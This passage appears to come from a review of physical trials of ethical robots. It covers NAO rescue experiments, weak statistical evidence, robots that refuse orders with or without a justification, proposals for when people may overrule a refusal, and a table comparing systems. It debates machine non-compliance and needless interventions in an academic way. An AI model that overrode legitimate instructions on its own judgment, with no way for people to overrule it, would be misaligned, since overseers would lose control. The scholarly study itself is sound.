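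The 2019 test of the conflict between rescue and obedience was more demanding than the 2017 one. In 2017, the robot was ordered to go to the safe place, so the rescue only delayed it. In 2019, the order was to go to A, the dangerous object that the stand-in human was also approaching. The ethical robot first disregarded the order and stopped the stand-in human. It then walked on to A, because an order outranks the robot's own safety. This run showed all three laws in their order of priority.

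In 2017, the stand-in human spoke the order aloud, and the ethical robot used speech recognition to understand it. In 2019, this step was simpler because the experimenters' script determined whether a destination counted as an order.

In the first four demonstrations, the team treated the area within 1 metre of A as dangerous. An unblocked stand-in human would have stopped half a metre from A, inside the danger zone, so a failed rescue would have counted as harm. For the last demonstration, the team reduced the danger zone to half a metre, so the stand-in human's obstacle avoidance would have stopped it at the edge of the zone even without a rescue.

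In both series, the stand-in human apparently stayed where it had stopped after the ethical robot left. A person would probably walk on as soon as the way was clear. The program would then predict danger again and send the robot back, and the robot might never finish its own task. A robot that can only block someone's path needs another way to end the danger, such as warning the person.

### What these trials leave open

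Five successes in five runs are weak evidence of reliability, because a robot that fails 45 per cent of the time has a 5 per cent chance of producing them. Even if all ten runs of the two rescue experiments in 2017 succeeded, the failure rate could still be as high as 26 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent, the team would need 299 runs without a failure. At five minutes a run, that would take about 25 hours, which is long but feasible for a NAO.

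More runs from the same starting positions would mainly measure the effects of noise. It would be more useful to vary the starting positions, the speeds and when the stand-in human turns towards the danger, to find the conditions in which the robot can no longer help, which a series of successes cannot show.

The ethical robots also moved faster than the stand-in humans, from about 1.4 times as fast in the tests with e-pucks to 2.7 times as fast in the 2017 tests with NAOs. To have the same advantage over a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second, a robot would have to move at between 2 and 3.7 metres per second, which would make it a hazard to anyone it moved towards.

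In the e-puck and NAO rescue trials, the experimenters gave the robot the position of every hazard and did not test whether it leaves people alone when they are safe. Every stand-in human that moved was heading for danger, so a robot that blocked anyone who moved would have produced the same rescues. The shell game did include such a test, because the ethical robot had to do nothing when the stand-in human was already heading for the correct button.

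A better series of tests would mix safe and dangerous destinations and count needless interventions as well as missed rescues. Both counts are needed because a designer can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other.

### Robots that refuse orders

The NAO gave no reason when it disregarded an order. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, argue that a machine's refusal is responsible only if the machine can justify it, and that people should be able to overrule some refusals. They summarise a scheme by Briggs and Scheutz, in which a robot asks five questions before it adopts an order as a goal:

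1. Does the robot know how to do the task?
2. Is it physically able to do it now?
3. Do its priorities and the timing allow it?
4. Does its social role oblige it to do the task?
5. Would the task violate any normative principle?

A failed test also gives the reason for the refusal. Suppose someone orders a robot to fetch a parcel and then walks towards a hole. The robot knows how to fetch parcels and is able to do so, but the order fails the third test because rescuing the person is more urgent. The robot could give the person this reason.

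Slavkovik and colleagues propose that whether a person can overrule a robot's refusal should depend on the reason for it. The person who gives an order may insist on it if it endangers only themselves, but not if it endangers others. If the order would damage the robot, they may insist only in an emergency. They may insist on an unlawful or unethical order if they understand what they are doing and accept liability. Under these rules, someone who knowingly walks towards the dangerous table could order the NAO to step aside, but the NAO's program does not include this option.

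The proposal is not entirely consistent. Its general rule lets people accept danger to themselves, but Slavkovik and colleagues say that the owner of a robot guide dog should have no choice when the dog refuses to cross the road because a car is running a red light. They also give a good reason for protecting bystanders, who have not consented to the risk. The victims of an unethical order haven't consented either, yet the rule on liability would apparently let an owner insist that an assistant send fraudulent emails after it refuses. The paper sets out a position and includes no robot trial.

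*Verbal Programming of Robot Behavior* (2019) includes a video in which someone tells a small real robot never to grab a person, but to say "I'm not allowed to" instead. The program converts this sentence into a rule that it checks before any grabbing action. If the rule applies, the program makes the action fail and the robot speaks the refusal. The robot cannot reliably tell whether an object is a human, so the demonstration shows only that it can obey the ban when someone supplies a fact about the object and rules for inferring from it that the object is a person.

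*Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020) examines how a robot should respond to requests for immoral actions. The researchers showed 81 people in the United States videos of staged conversations with Pepper, a humanoid robot, and asked how appropriate its responses were. They decided against live conversations because each participant would have had to ask the robot for something they believed to be immoral.

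### Trials with human participants

Tests of rescues face the same difficulty, because researchers cannot send volunteers towards a real hazard. They could use a harmless substitute, such as a marked area of floor where a player loses points in a game. The navigation study by Stratton and colleagues shows that trials with moving robots and volunteers are practical. In a similar trial of an ethical layer, the volunteers might step round the robot, ignore it or object to its interference, none of which the stand-in humans did in the Bristol trials.

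Shim and Arkin's health-care governor is the ethical module most likely to have been tested with participants. Nallur says it had a user study, and *Implementations in Machine Ethics* lists it among the systems tested by non-experts. These descriptions do not establish that patients and caregivers interacted with the robot in person. Nallur also says GenEth had a user study, but the Andersons' main evaluation gave ethicists written dilemmas and required no robot.

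In *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022) surveyed ordinary adults and ethics experts about what a robot should do in two situations, sorting pills with an older adult and playing a game with a child. The adults gave their own ethical choices, while the experts applied formal frameworks such as utilitarianism and Kantian ethics. In the riskier pill-sorting task, the adults were cautious about letting the robot deceive someone who was performing badly, as were the experts under most of the frameworks. Chen and colleagues used the surveys to develop an architecture for ethical robots. Such surveys can help developers write rules, but people may react differently when a robot corrects them over their medicine.

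### The systems compared

The table gives the highest level of test for each of the main systems described so far.

| Level | System | Robot | Rules | Reported tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Arkin's military governor | autonomous weapon | laws of war and rules of engagement | demonstration with prepared information about targets |
| Simulation | ETHAN | hypothetical unmanned aircraft | principles ranked by context | proofs |
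| Simulation | Consequence engine of 2015 | robot on a 5 by 5 grid | severity of harm, people first | proofs and calculated probabilities |
| Simulation | HERA | simulated robots | several ethical principles | example dilemmas |
| Simulation | ALMI rules | TIAGo prototype, not used to test the rules | SLEEC | automatic checks for conflicts |
| Simulation | Geisslinger and colleagues' planner | car | weighted principles of risk | simulated traffic |
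| Simulation | Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut's governor | robot arm | learned risk score | 2,782 written descriptions |
| Simulation | Sermanet and colleagues' constitutions | none | generated written rules | 2,273 instructions |
| Staged | Winfield and colleagues' ethical robot | e-pucks | person's safety first | 33 runs with two stand-in humans; other runs not counted |
| Staged | Vanderelst and Winfield's ethical layer | two NAOs | Asimov's laws as a score | four experiments, apparently five runs each |
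| Staged | Bremner and colleagues' ethical layer | two NAOs | Asimov's laws in a fixed order | five demonstrations, one run of each shown |
| Staged | Shell game | two NAOs | outcome for the player | 18 runs, 6 of them with the ethical version |
| Staged | GenEth | NAO | duties learned from ethicists | prototype demonstration |
| Staged | Akratic robot | NAO | obligations towards a prisoner | demonstration |
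| Staged | *Verbal Programming of Robot Behavior* | small robot | spoken ban on grabbing people | video demonstration |
| Staged | *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* | Pepper | limits on immoral requests | scripted videos, rated by 81 people |
| Staged | Thornton's speed control | experimental car | values of the people affected | runs on a closed course |
| Staged | Rulebooks | Renault Zoe | ranked driving rules | unavoidable crash with simulated vehicles |
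| Staged | Safe-ROS | Scout Mini | stop within 5 cm of an obstacle | laboratory runs, not counted |
| Staged | RoboGuard | Jackal | written rules turned into formulas | 35 harmful requests and 10 safe tasks |
| Staged | De Sanctis and colleagues' rehabilitation rules | ARI | SLEEC | demonstration of one rule |
| Participant, if the user study involved the robot | Shim and Arkin's health-care governor | care robot | duties of patients and caregivers | user study |
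| Field | AutoRT | 53 mobile robots | written constitution | about 77,000 attempts |

AutoRT is the only system in the table with a field test. Its constitution excluded tasks involving people, so the test provides little evidence about how a robot should treat someone it is meant to help.

The numbers in the last column count different things. All 35 of RoboGuard's requests were meant to make the robot do harm, whereas most of AutoRT's attempts were ordinary tasks with everyday objects. Testing one well-chosen conflict between two rules can reveal more about an ethical layer than running a thousand tasks that raise no ethical question.

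### Whether physical tests are still rare

In 2017, Vanderelst and Winfield knew of only two earlier efforts to give real robots moral principles: the Andersons' work, which they dated to 2010, and the e-pucks. Two years later, Bremner and colleagues listed GenEth, the akratic robot and the Bristol group's own work. Bringsjord and colleagues had published their work on the akratic robot in 2014, so the 2017 list was incomplete.

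The 2019 list is now out of date as well. Since then, De Sanctis and colleagues have demonstrated a SLEEC rule on ARI, and researchers have run AutoRT and RoboGuard on real robots with written rules against harming people. The last two belong on the list by the standard that admitted the NAO robots, whose rules concerned little besides safety and obedience. A strict reader might still exclude them because a language model interprets their rules, most of which also concern safety.

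Winfield said in 2025 that very few explicit ethical agents had been demonstrated, which is reasonable even with the newer systems included. He also said that none was in real-world use, but whether that is right depends on whether AutoRT's supervised robots count. He described the e-puck rescue as, to his knowledge, the world's first demonstration of an explicitly ethical robot. That is hard to reconcile with his 2017 paper, which credited the Andersons with earlier work on a physical robot.

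The two general reviews from 2020 do not establish how many physical tests there have been. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* classifies 50 systems and reports that about a quarter used a robot, but this figure includes simulated robots. When an author has several papers on similar systems, the review covers only one, so it leaves out some repeated trials. Nallur's comparison has columns for user studies and simulations but none for physical trials without human participants, so it lists the 2017 NAO experiments as a simulation.

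The trials are also hard to compare because there is no agreed way to validate such systems. More than half of the systems in *Implementations in Machine Ethics* had only an informal evaluation or none at all. Each team chose its own scene and its own definition of a correct result, so a rescue rate from the e-puck arena cannot show whether that robot was better or worse than the NAO, even though both followed versions of the same law.
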